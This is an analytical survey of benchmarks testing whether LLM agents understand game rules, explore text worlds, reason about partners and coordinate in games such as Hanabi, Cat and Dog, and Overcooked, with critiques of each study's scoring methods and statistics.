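Gemini 2.5 Pro listed all the legal actions correctly in only 15% of chess positions. But when it chose its own sequences of five moves, at least 91.5% of the sequences must have been entirely legal. This minimum follows from its average partial credit of 0.915 out of 1, since the study gave partial credit for states that were nearly right but no credit if any move was illegal. The result supports the earlier point that an agent can act legally without being able to list all its options. However, the sequences began from the opening position, where a model can rely on familiar chess openings.

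Accuracy fell as the move sequences got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the final state exactly right 86.3% of the time after one given move, 80.0% after three, 73.4% after five and 70.3% after ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.9% after one move to 50.7% after ten.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.3% after one move, well below its 95.6% on the next-state task, which also involves a single move but does not require the model to work out the starting state from the rules first. Two small versions of checkers account for more than half of the gap, as Gemini's score on them dropped from 100% to zero. Their descriptions list the white squares at the start, but no rule derives those facts again, so they should vanish after the first move. Models often kept them, which is wrong under the stated rules. A person would probably make the same mistake, since squares on a real board do not vanish.

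World knowledge interfered more clearly in a trading game called Farmers. Its description lacks two rules that common sense would suggest, under which a player who buys or grows one commodity loses any of a different type. Models still applied these rules when predicting states. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so too, although it pointed out that the rules were absent when Świechowski and colleagues asked whether the description contained mistakes.

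The researchers also replaced the names in the rules, as in Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on five given moves fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 38.9% to 7.9% with random strings and 1.4% with dictionary words. Gemini could evidently get many answers right from the logic of the rules alone, while GPT-OSS depended heavily on the names.

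Format errors affected this study too. In a game called Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30% on five given moves, while the generally weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified the relevant facts but repeatedly misplaced the brackets, which made its answers invalid.

### A rule that models rarely used

Tests with the card game Exploding Kittens show most clearly the difference between playing legally and using the rules. Players take turns playing cards and then drawing one, and a player who draws the Exploding Kitten loses unless they hold a card that defuses it. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) trained agents for a two-player version by having them play many games, then tested them against two open-weight language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the trained agents, converted to text, and the same list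 of legal moves. They had no retries, and a random legal move replaced any illegal one.

Gemma named an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions (0.016%), and Qwen never did. The program could read every reply from both models. But Gemma won only 13.3% of its games against the trained agents, and Qwen won 10.5%. Against a player that chose moves at random, Gemma won 66% and Qwen won 50%.

One reason may be how the language models used the Attack card, which ends a player's turn without a draw and makes the opponent take extra turns. If the player already owes turns, the opponent must take all of those plus two more, so a player who owes two turns can leave the opponent owing four. Ananda Kumar calls this *stacking* and considers it the strongest move of its kind in the game. The prompt included the rule word for word, but only 3.7% of Gemma's Attacks and 0.6% of Qwen's were stacked, compared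 with 31.9% of the trained agents'.

These percentages alone are not a fair comparison, because a player can stack only when it already owes turns, which depends on how often its opponent attacks. Ananda Kumar points out that 104 of Gemma's 246 stacked Attacks came from its 200 games against the random player, which attacks often. Against the trained agents alone, Gemma's rate was 2.4% and Qwen's was 0.4%. The trained agents' 31.9% comes from games against one another, so the opponents were at least similar. But a model that plays its Attack cards early will have fewer left when it owes turns. A better measure would be how often a player played an Attack when it owed turns and held one. The gap is large enough that differences in opportunity seem unlikely to explain all of it.

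Ananda Kumar concludes that the models know the rule but rarely use it. There is good evidence that they rarely use it, but the only evidence that they know it is that it was in the prompt. The models may have overlooked the rule, lost track of the turns they owed, or understood both and failed to see the advantage of using the rule. Asking them what would happen if they played an Attack while owing two turns would help distinguish these explanations.

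Even without the list, an illegal-move rate could not have revealed this problem, because the stacking rule describes an effect of the Attack card, and a player can use the card legally without knowing that effect. With the list in the prompt, Gemma's 0.016% rate is mainly evidence that it could copy an option accurately. A low rate is much better evidence of understanding when the model has no list or retries, the rules are unfamiliar, and random choices would often be illegal. Then the model must be checking the preconditions of the moves it wants to make. It may still know little about the moves it never considers, or about what its legal moves will do.

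## Task-to-Quiz: questions about the world after the task is done

Most of the tests so far describe the state of the world in the prompt, but an agent in an unfamiliar building has to discover it by walking through rooms, opening containers and trying doors. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose Task-to-Quiz, a method for measuring how much an agent learns in the process. The agent first carries out a set of tasks in a text adventure, then answers questions about the adventure's world from its memory of what happened.

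### Choosing the tasks

The worlds run in TextWorld, a program for building text adventures, so the researchers have a complete list of each world's rooms, passages, objects and locks. They lock 40% of the doors or containers while keeping the game solvable, and add useless objects and keys as distractions.

An agent with a single errand might see only two rooms out of twenty. Liu and colleagues therefore choose tasks that together cover everything reachable, which is a version of the *set-cover problem*. For each room and object, a program creates a candidate task *s* and a sequence of actions that completes it. Cover(*s*) is the set of rooms and objects involved in that sequence. If *U* is the set of things that no chosen task covers yet, the program picks the task with the largest

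Gain(Cover(*s*) ∩ *U*),

removes what it covers from *U*, and repeats until nothing is left. Gain adds up weights, and objects and interactions count for more than rooms.

Suppose a world has a hall, a kitchen with an apple, and a bedroom with a chest, and that each room is worth 1 and each object 2. Two tasks go through the hall, one to fetch the apple and one to open the chest, and each is worth 4. If the program picks the apple task first, the chest task is then worth only 3 because the hall has already been counted, and the two tasks together cover every room and object.

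This guarantee applies to the program's own solutions. An agent that gets stuck in the hall will not see the kitchen, even if the task was designed to take it there.

The resulting benchmark, T2QBench, has 30 worlds, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. The ten easy worlds have 3–5 rooms each, and the ten hard ones have 16–20 rooms and about 30 objects.

### Questions that the agent may be unable to answer

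A program turns the facts of each world into five types of question:

- **Location:** where an object is.
- **Connection:** whether the player can go from one place to another.
- **Direction:** which way one place lies from another.
- **Key and lock:** which key opens a given lock.
- **Hidden property:** whether a box is locked, for example, which the agent can learn only by trying to open it.

Each question has checkpoints, the minimum an agent must have done to be expected to know the answer. For "Where is the apple?", the checkpoint is reaching the kitchen. The correct answer is "kitchen" if the agent went there and "non-answerable" if it did not, and the quiz prompt explicitly allows the second reply. An agent that never entered the kitchen therefore gets no credit for guessing "kitchen" from the general knowledge that apples are often kept there.

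The checkpoints miss some ways an agent can learn a fact. In one sample task, the agent's instructions are to recover a key "from the floor of the canteen". An agent that failed to reach the canteen would still have read where the key was, but the answer "canteen" would be wrong under the checkpoint rule.

Liu and colleagues report two scores. The *task success rate* is the number of completed tasks divided by the number of tasks. The *environment understanding score* is

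EUS = (1/|*Q*|) Σ 1[*â*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ\*],

where *Q* is the set of questions, *â*ⱼ is the agent's answer to question *j*, and *a*ⱼ\* is the correct answer given what that agent did. The bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

### High task success, low quiz scores

The table shows results for four models from 2025 that kept their full history in the prompt. The last row adds A-MEM, a memory system that stores and retrieves notes.

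| Model | Tasks completed | Whole quiz | Hidden property | Key and lock | Direction | Connection | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75% | 50.23% | 35.93% | 43.53% | 45.68% | 51.66% | 62.52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.84% | 54.25% | 27.58% | 49.41% | 53.09% | 59.48% | 68.41% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16% | 52.41% | 35.65% | 38.24% | 53.33% | 56.40% | 62.85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38% | 58.55% | 43.65% | 44.30% | 58.90% | 69.87% | 63.38% |
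| Qwen3-32B with A-MEM | 18.30% | 60.29% | 46.52% | 44.12% | 66.67% | 71.33% | 61.05% |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but scored eight points lower on the quiz. Liu and colleagues conclude that "doing is different from knowing".

All four models did worst on hidden properties when they kept their full history. Liu and colleagues blame a lack of exploration, since agents that try to finish a task quickly have no reason to test every box. But an agent that left a box alone can still get full marks by replying "non-answerable", so low scores must come from agents that misremember what they found out or guess about what they did not. Liu and colleagues' breakdown fits this, because models did poorly on property questions whether or not they had discovered the property. The wording may also contribute. The questions are about the game's *initial* state, so an agent that unlocks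 a door and later describes it as unlocked may lose marks for recalling the wrong moment.

Liu and colleagues tested three memory systems with each of the three open-weight models. Task success fell in all nine combinations, by 7 to 22 percentage points, and the quiz score rose in only two, by 0.3 and 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that the systems' summaries lose details that the full history keeps. These worlds are also small enough for the full history to fit in the prompt, so a memory system has little room to improve results.

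### Can an agent gain by exploring less?

An agent that explores less faces more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable". Let *u* be the share of such questions, and let *A*ᵤ and *A*ₖ be the agent's accuracy on unanswerable and answerable questions. Then

EUS = *uA*ᵤ + (1 − *u*)*A*ₖ.

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of the unanswerable questions and gets 40% of the answerable ones right. If a quarter of its questions are unanswerable, it scores 50%. If it explores less, so that half are unanswerable, it scores 60%, although it understands the world no better. An agent could stay in the first room of a twenty-room world, answer "non-answerable" to nearly everything, and get a nearly perfect score. An agent that tends to guess instead of answering "non-answerable" would score lower if it explored less.

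This seems to have affected the results. Qwen3-32B answered about 165 more questions correctly than GPT-5.1, and about 130 of these were about connections and directions. Liu and colleagues say models could often get these types of question right by answering "non-answerable", because they had not visited the relevant places. The agent with the highest quiz score in the study, 60.29%, completed only 41 of 224 tasks. However, failing tasks does not always raise the quiz score. When GLM-4.6 used a memory system named Mem0, its task success fell by 22 points and its quiz score fell by 6.

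The same problem affects a comparison across difficulty levels. GLM-4.6 completed every easy task and far fewer of the hard ones, but its quiz score stayed fairly steady. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the quiz measures something more structural than task success. But an agent that fails more tasks in a larger world probably leaves more of it unseen, and the extra unanswerable questions could keep its quiz score from falling.

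Liu and colleagues do not control for this. They compare accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions in an appendix, but they do not report how much of the world each model explored or compare models on questions that all of them could answer. Qwen3-32B's higher score means it more often gave the right reply for what it had seen, but it could still have known less about the world than GPT-5.1.

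*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) gives no points for admitting ignorance. Its agent plays *Outer Wilds*, a game in which the solar system resets about every 22 minutes and the player keeps only what they have learned. After each round, the agent answers the same 164 questions and cites moments from its recorded play as evidence. Over eight rounds, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol raised its share of correct answers from 14.6% to 26.8%, although after the third round it uncovered no new ship's log entries of the kind the benchmark counts. Because the questions stayed the same, this is better evidence that knowledge and progress don't always rise together. However, the agent kept reaching new places, so its progress had not stopped entirely. In the last round, its cited evidence supported only 59–68% of its correct answers, depending on which of two models judged them. The game came out in 2019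 and has a public wiki, so some of the unsupported answers may have come from training.

### Measuring exploration separately

The missing measure is coverage, the share of discoverable facts that an agent finds. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore three text environments without a task. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the facts on the researchers' list, GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and the small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell to 18.8%. This supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that training agents to finish tasks discourages exploration.

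Ye and colleagues also gave each model's notes to the same Qwen3-4B agent before it attempted tasks. Claude's notes raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B's own notes lowered it by 2.2. Knowledge of the world can therefore help an agent act, if the exploration behind that knowledge was thorough enough.

Another approach is to keep the evidence the same for every model. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models spatial questions about rooms they had seen in images. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% when it received a ready-made record of an exploration and 46.0% when it had to explore for itself. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 60.5% to 57.3%. Giving every model in Task-to-Quiz the same record would show which model understands that record best, and the difference from each model's ordinary score would show the effect of its own exploration.

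A quiz also needs a baseline without exploration. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) sent a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to find objects in simulated houses. It reached none of its 200 targets, yet answered 45.5% of multiple-choice questions about the route it should have taken. Given only the question, the answer options and the name of the target's room, it scored 45.4%. With images from a successful route, it scored 57.4%. Most of its score after exploring could therefore have come from guessing. Task-to-Quiz is less vulnerable to guessing because it marks correct guesses about unseen rooms as wrong, but an agent can still guess the answer to a yes-or-no question about a room it visited.

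Even with good coverage, an agent can fail to record what it sees or forget it later. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) scores these steps separately in a building-inspection test. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to rely on its own context, its final map contained 43% of the objects it had seen, compared with 77% when it had a program to keep its notes. But with the program it also stopped exploring sooner, and saw 57% of the objects in the building instead of 78%. The researchers had turned off its reasoning mode, so these figures may understate what it can do. A single quiz score would not have separated the better record-keeping from the reduced exploration.

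### A quiz for a team

Suppose two agents split up in a house. Ada goes to the kitchen and sees the apple, while Ben goes to the bedroom. If asked where the apple is, Ada should say "the kitchen" and Ben should say that he cannot know. Once Ada tells him, he should also say "the kitchen", although he has never been there. The checkpoints would therefore have to include the messages each agent received as well as the places it visited.

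The quiz would also need questions about who knows what. If Ben saw Ada go into the kitchen, he may not know where the apple is, but he should know whom to ask. LLM-Coordination already has separate multiple-choice questions on the environment, the partner and the joint plan. The quiz would need questions about time as well. If Ada moves the apple after telling Ben where it is, his belief is out of date, and a quiz about the initial state would not detect this.

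To find the cause of a wrong answer, researchers could quiz each agent before and after the team talks, and also quiz a single model that has both agents' records. If the single model can locate the apple but Ben cannot, the error probably came from how the agents communicated. Having the agents follow fixed routes would keep differences in exploration from affecting the comparison.

Several studies cover parts of this design, but none appears to combine self-directed exploration with a record of what each agent has seen and been told. In Patel, Dorbala and Bedi's *Multi-LLM QA with Embodied Exploration* (2024), agents explore a house independently, and the system combines their answers through debate, majority vote or a trained model. The questions in *MA-EgoQA* (2026) require video from several agents, which tests whether a system can pool the agents' records. In *Communicating about Space*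 (2026), two agents receive different pictures of the same room and have to talk so that one of them can answer a question.

*SpatialToM*, by Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026), is the closest match for questions about who knows what. A model watches videos recorded from one agent's viewpoint and answers questions about what a second agent has seen, knows or will do. A program works out the correct answers from both agents' histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.9% on questions about what the second agent had seen and in what order, compared with 41.6% for Gemini 4 Argon and 35.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Much of the difficulty was visual. When Yin and colleagues replaced the videos with complete written records of the scene and both agents' movements, GPT-6 Astra's score on a sample of 280 questions of all types rose from 61.1% to 87.1%.

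GPT-6 Astra handled uncertainty no better with the written records than with the videos. In one type of question, the model has to work out which of two similar objects the other agent means, and "unsure" is sometimes correct. GPT-6 Astra answered "unsure" to all 20 of these questions in both conditions. It scored 50% each time because ten of the questions were undecidable, so, as in Task-to-Quiz, its total score included credit for an answer it gave regardless of the question.

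Yin and colleagues also checked whether the model used such knowledge in planning. In a pair of videos, two agents must each collect an object from a different cabinet at the same time, without communicating. Under a stated rule, the partner goes to the object it has seen. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra located both objects and correctly predicted where the partner would go in each video. When it had to plan, it chose the same cabinet both times, although the partner was going to that cabinet in one of the videos.

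## LLM-Coordination: separate questions on the environment, the partner and the joint plan

A test that scored only GPT-6 Astra's choice of cabinet could not have shown which step went wrong. In LLM-Coordination, Agashe and colleagues test the steps separately, with some questions about the environment, some about what the partner knows or intends, and some about the best next action. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others know or intend *theory of mind*. The same models also play whole games, so the researchers can check whether models that answer well also play well.

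### Four cooperative games

The players share all rewards in each of the four games, which include Overcooked-AI, Collab Capture and Collab Escape. In Collab Capture, two agents chase an adversary through connected rooms. The buttons that control the doors are in other rooms, so an agent may help more by going to a button than by joining the chase. In Collab Escape, two agents must repair two generators to open an exit while an adversary hunts them. The team wins if either agent gets out, so one agent may help most by luring the adversary away.

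The fourth game, Hanabi, uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and each card on a stack is worth a point. Since players see only their partner's cards, they depend on hints. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint:** spend one of eight shared tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number.
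- **Discard a card:** regain a token and draw a new card.
- **Play a card:** if it is the next one its stack needs, it scores. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of three lives.

The game ends when the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one turn after the deck runs out. Under the rules in the prompt, a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

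One sample question shows why giving a hint requires thinking about the partner. No cards are on the table yet, and Bob holds a red 3, a white 1, a green 3, a white 4 and a blue 4. Alice wants him to play the white 1. Pointing out his white cards would mark two cards without telling him which to play. If she points out his 1s instead, she marks only the white 1, and he can play it without knowing its colour because every stack needs a 1.

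### Three questions about one kitchen

The question suite has 66 scenarios, 25 from Overcooked, 28 from Hanabi and 13 from the other two games. Agashe and colleagues picked them by hand, wrote three multiple-choice questions for each, and removed any that seemed ambiguous.

In one Overcooked kitchen, Alice stands at the onion supply holding an onion. Bob stands empty-handed at a pot that contains one onion. The pot is six steps away for Alice, and Bob is in her way, but both of them can reach the same spot on a shared counter. The three questions would be:

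- **Environment:** How many more onions does the pot need?
- **Partner:** What action does Bob intend to take? The 13 options include fetching an onion or a plate, taking something from the counter, and waiting.
- **Joint plan:** What is the best next action for Alice?

(The first question is based on one the benchmark asks about a different kitchen.) The pot needs two more onions. Alice should probably put hers on the spot both can reach, so that Bob can put it in the pot. But what Bob intends to do depends on what he expects Alice to do. He should stay and take the onion if he expects her to pass it, and move if he expects her to carry it. Answering the partner question therefore already requires some idea of the joint plan.

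The question types overlap more in Hanabi. The question about which hint to give Bob counts as a partner question, although Alice has to choose an action. Another sample question is about what Alice can infer from Bob's previous action. Alice learns from the description that her last card is a white 5 and that the white stack needs one, but the description leaves out what Bob did, so a model can answer correctly without thinking about Bob.

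### Results for the models of 2023 and 2024

The best model, GPT-4-turbo, got more than 80% of the environment questions right but less than 40% of the planning questions. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did well on the partner questions, but most other models did worse on these than on the environment questions. Some open-weight models did worse than random guessing on the planning questions.

Part of the gap between the environment and planning scores must come from the number of answer options. The sample environment questions have three or five options, so guessing would get 20–33% of them right. A typical Hanabi turn offers 16 actions, so guessing would be right 6% of the time.

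The table shows the scores of the four models that played whole games, each playing only with copies of itself. The Overcooked column gives each model's average score across the five original kitchens.

| Model | Overcooked | Hanabi (of 25) | Collab Capture | Collab Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 183 | 13.33 | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 135 | 8.33 | 100% | 67% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 101 | 0.33 | 92% | 50% |
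| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48 | 1.33 | 67% | 33% |

GPT-4-turbo beat two agents trained by self-play in three of the five kitchens. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, it scored 180 and they scored 152 and 170. But in Coordination Ring it scored only 140, while they scored 191 and 174, so the claim by Agashe and colleagues that it matched or beat trained agents across all layouts is too strong. In Hanabi it scored far below trained agents, which average about 24.

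The original results table for the last two games swaps two labels, giving a "capture rate" for Collab Escape and an "escape rate" for Collab Capture. The trial counts confirm that the game names are right and the rate labels are wrong. Collab Capture has four scenarios with three trials each, and 11 successes out of 12 rounds to 92%. Collab Escape has two scenarios, so its six trials could not produce 92%.

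GPT-4-turbo's average score of 13.33 in Hanabi depended on two extra prompts. Before each move, one asked the model to interpret its partner's last action and suggest a useful hint. After the model chose a move, the other asked whether the move followed the rules and was safe. Removing the first prompt lowered the average to 10.33. Removing both lowered it to 4.33, and the team lost all three lives in every game. Under the rules given to the model, those games were worth zero, so the researchers must have counted the cards played before the third mistake.

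The safety check thus had about twice the effect of the partner reasoning. The averages appear to come from three games each, so the three-point effect of partner reasoning is suggestive at best. The extra prompt also let the model write out more reasoning, which may have helped regardless of the topic. In Collab Escape, removing partner reasoning lowered the success rate from 83% to 50%, but that is a drop from five wins to three in six games.

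### Whether the answers predict play

Agashe and colleagues correlated the models' scores on the questions with their scores in the games. Overcooked scores correlated strongly with scores on the environment questions and less strongly with scores on the partner questions, while Hanabi scores correlated strongly with both. This fits the idea that Hanabi demands more theory of mind, but each correlation comes from only the four models in the table above. With four points, even a correlation of 0.94 is not significant at the usual 5% level, so differences between two correlations mean very little. GPT-4-turbo was also best or joint best at every game, so any test on which it happened to score highest would tend to correlate with all of them.

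The planning questions resemble the decisions an agent makes on each turn, yet a model that answered most of them incorrectly played Overcooked well. This is probably because the researchers chose difficult moments with a single best answer. Most moments in the game are easier, and often several actions are good enough.

The harness also did some of the reasoning that the environment questions are supposed to measure. In Hanabi, it listed what each hidden card could still be. It also stated which card each stack needed next, because models often failed to work this out. In Overcooked, the prompt included conventions that the two chefs had supposedly agreed on. In all four games, models chose from a list of legal actions, which hid precondition errors. Hanabi is a partial exception because playing a wrong card is legal but loses a life, which reveals a mistake about whether the card would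 fit.

### Hanabi in 2026

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The best reasoning models averaged about 15–18 points, compared with roughly 18–23 for experienced human players. Most reasoning models scored above 13, and most non-reasoning models scored below 10. Here too, teams kept their points when a third lost life ended the game, so these averages are higher than they would be under the strict rules.

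In one version of the test, the game program listed every possibility that earlier hints had left open for each card. In another, the models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn, and scores fell by about 3.7 points for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and 1.2 for o3. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were evidently relying on the program to track part of the game for them, so that part of their weakness concerns the state of the game more than their partner's intentions. But having the lists did not guarantee that a model would use them well. In a test on a single deal, Grok-3-mini did slightly better with a prompt that left them out.

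Models of late 2026 perform closer to trained agents when they write a program to play the game for them. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that programs by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 21.93 points in two-player Hanabi when paired with copies of themselves and 18.74 when paired with programs from separate runs. Coordination is difficult partly because a hint can mean more than its literal content. For instance, *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a rule-based player named Full that treats the hints it receives as signals to play a card. Two programs that differ on such a convention will misread each other's hints even if both play well.

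Supplying a convention seems to remove most of this loss. In a setting based on the H-Group conventions, which human players have published, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 21.53 when paired with themselves and 21.11 when paired across separate runs. Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 21.81 and 20.80. Both also scored about 20 with an existing Hanabi program, probably because it follows the same conventions. The trained agents scored only 4–6 with that program. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna's score with itself fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when it was given the conventions, which suggests that a convention helps only if the agent can carry it out.

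### How far ahead to think about a partner

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found that the benefit of more reasoning about a partner depends on how the partner reasons. More is therefore not always better, although the ablation in LLM-Coordination might suggest so. They built agents of three orders from Llama 3.3 70B. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, and an order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1.

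In the simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose A or B, and both earn five points if they choose differently. Suppose both have just chosen A. An order-0 agent switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents of the same order therefore make the same choice and fail again. A pair succeeds if their orders differ by exactly one.

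When agents could see only the previous round, matched pairs scored the maximum of 75 points and all other pairs scored zero. In a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen, matched pairs finished in 44–51 steps on average, while mismatched pairs took 84–100 steps, with a limit of 100.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order during the game. It predicts the partner's next move under each of the three assumptions and keeps track of which predictions come true. One version always trusts the order with the fewest errors so far. Another chooses an order at random, with probabilities proportional to weights. If order *k* predicts wrongly, its weight changes by

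*w*ₖ ← *w*ₖ × *e*⁻¹.

Both versions scored at least 70 points with every fixed partner. But two copies of the first version scored zero together, presumably because they kept revising their estimates at the same time and in the same way. Two copies of the second version scored 64–68, since their random choices eventually made them act differently from each other.

These tasks exaggerate how much the order matters, because the researchers started each choosing game with a clash and made the kitchen symmetrical. With three options instead of two, and more randomness in the model's output, mismatched pairs scored 35–66 points and matched pairs scored 47–74. Even so, the results are evidence against using a fixed answer key for questions about a partner, because a partner's next move depends on how that partner thinks.

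Even a correct prediction may not change what an agent does. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, paired agents with partners that preferred particular kitchen jobs. They compared an existing agent, ProAgent, with their own, which drops its current job when the partner's actions contradict its estimate of what the partner is doing. Both used GPT-4o. In an open kitchen, the two had almost the same accuracy about the partner's current job, 78% and 79%. But ProAgent had a correct estimate and still chose or continued an unhelpful job at a rate of 41%, against 20% for the new agent. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of all decisions or only of those with a correct estimate.)

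This is better evidence than the correlations in LLM-Coordination, because accuracy about the partner stayed the same while behaviour changed. In the open kitchen, the new agent scored more than twice as high as ProAgent with two groups of partners, and slightly lower with the third. Both agents scored close to zero in Forced Coordination, so the main obstacle there was something else, perhaps planning.

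### Cat and Dog

Agashe and colleagues concluded that language model agents cope well with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, those partners were trained with a method designed to avoid private conventions, which makes their hints easier for a newcomer to read. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler game, Cat and Dog, in which the only difficulty is the lack of a convention.

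Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall that blocks Bob's view. She can end the game for one point, remove the wall and lose five points, turn on a light that Bob can see, or leave the light off. Turning on the light loses no points. Bob then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains half a point. The two share all points and cannot talk beforehand.

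If both knew that "on" meant "cat", they could score 10 every time. But "on" could just as well mean "dog". If Alice removes the wall, Bob guesses correctly and they score 10 − 5 = 5. If she uses the light instead, and Bob shares her convention with probability *q* and always guesses, the expected score is

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10.

This exceeds five only if *q* is above 75%. With an unfamiliar partner and no reason to prefer either meaning, *q* is 50%, so Alice should remove the wall.

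The agents often did not decline. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither meaning of "on" was inherently better, then used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog and did not consider declining. Several models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light conveyed no information. Hayler and colleagues point out that the game cannot show whether an agent reasoned poorly about its partner or failed to notice that no convention exists.

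Newer models were not consistently better. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol only 11%. The older GPT-5.2 had removed it about 75% of the time, and the small model Qwen3-14B more than 95%.

The agents also tried to coordinate using world knowledge about the meanings and spellings of names, which the payoffs do not depend on. When models wrote programs to play Cat and Dog, many put the words in alphabetical order, where "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on". But some programs listed "on" first and matched it with the cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1 and matched "off" with the cat. A German description could reverse the order of the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Replacing "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light made the GPT models remove the wall more often, although the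 rewards were the same.

Names can help players coordinate if everyone uses them in the same way. In a small card game with two equally good conventions, programs from different models nearly always settled on the same one, matching the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2. They averaged 9.53 points, compared with 8 for the safe option. In another game, the players could choose any lever as long as they chose the same one. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and a different one had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one that paid more.

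Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Four models playing Cat and Dog in every combination had averaged about 3.3 points without it. All 16 combinations scored exactly 5 with the instruction, though with only five games in each.

The same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, where the players can establish a convention in the early rounds and use it in later ones. Grok 4.1 Fast, playing with a copy of itself, averaged 95.8 points out of 100 without the instruction. With the instruction, it paid to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

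## Collab-Overcooked and ParaCook: action errors in shared kitchens

In Cat and Dog, the players cannot talk, and every action is always possible. In practice, agents that work together can usually exchange messages, but they may need a partner for actions they cannot do themselves. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation in a kitchen where two agents can talk freely and neither can make a dish alone.

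### A kitchen that neither agent can run alone

A counter divides the kitchen, as in Forced Coordination. Alice, the assistant, can reach the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob, the chef, can reach a pot, an oven and the delivery point. They pass things to each other by putting them on the counter. Both see the state of the whole kitchen, but only Bob has the recipe, which Sun and colleagues call *asymmetric task knowledge*.

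Bob's recipe for baked pumpkin soup has four steps, and the first is to cut a pumpkin into slices. He can't reach the pumpkins or the chopping board, so he has to ask Alice. This step takes her five actions: pick up a pumpkin, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the slices, and put them on the counter. Bob must write out the actions he wants in a formal request and also send her a message in ordinary language. To do this well, he needs to know the recipe, what he cannot do, what Alice can do, and the preconditions of her actions.

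The prompt supplies much of this. It lists the equipment on each side and tells the agents to request anything that only their partner can do. The test is therefore more about whether Bob accounts for his limits when he plans than whether he can discover them. The harness also has an action validator that allows retries.

The benchmark has 30 dishes at six levels of difficulty. The five dishes at each level use different ingredients but need the same work. The number of actions one agent must perform to help the other rises from two for a baked bell pepper (level 1) to 17 for a patty made from three vegetables (level 6).

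### Scoring the actions as well as the dish

A failed order does not show how far the team got. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote reference sequences of actions for each dish and compared what each agent did with them. Their *Trajectory Efficiency Score* for an agent that has taken *n* actions is

TES = max over *j* of [(1 + *β*²) × *D*ⱼ / (*m*ⱼ + *β*² × *n*)].

Here *m*ⱼ is the number of actions in reference sequence *j*, and *D*ⱼ is the number of those actions the agent matched in order. The constant *β* sets how much extra actions lower the agent's score, and the researchers use 0.95. If a dish has several valid sequences, the agent gets its best score among them.

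Suppose the reference has four actions, and the agent takes six that include all four in the right order. Then

TES = (1.9025 × 4) / (4 + 0.9025 × 6) = 7.61 / 9.415 ≈ 0.81.

Without the two extra actions, the agent would have scored 1.

TES only counts matches that start from the first reference action and don't skip any. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the reference is to pick up tofu, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the chopped tofu, and put that on the counter. The agent gets the first three actions right but then picks up an egg and puts it on the counter. ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap between texts, gives this 0.8, because "put it on the counter" appears in both sequences. TES gives it 0.6, which seems fairer because the egg wasn't needed.

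The rule can also be too strict. In the reference sequence for the pumpkin soup, Alice deals with the pumpkin before she fetches a dish. If she fetched the dish first, Bob could still make the soup, perhaps slightly later, but she would match only five of her seven reference actions and score 0.71.

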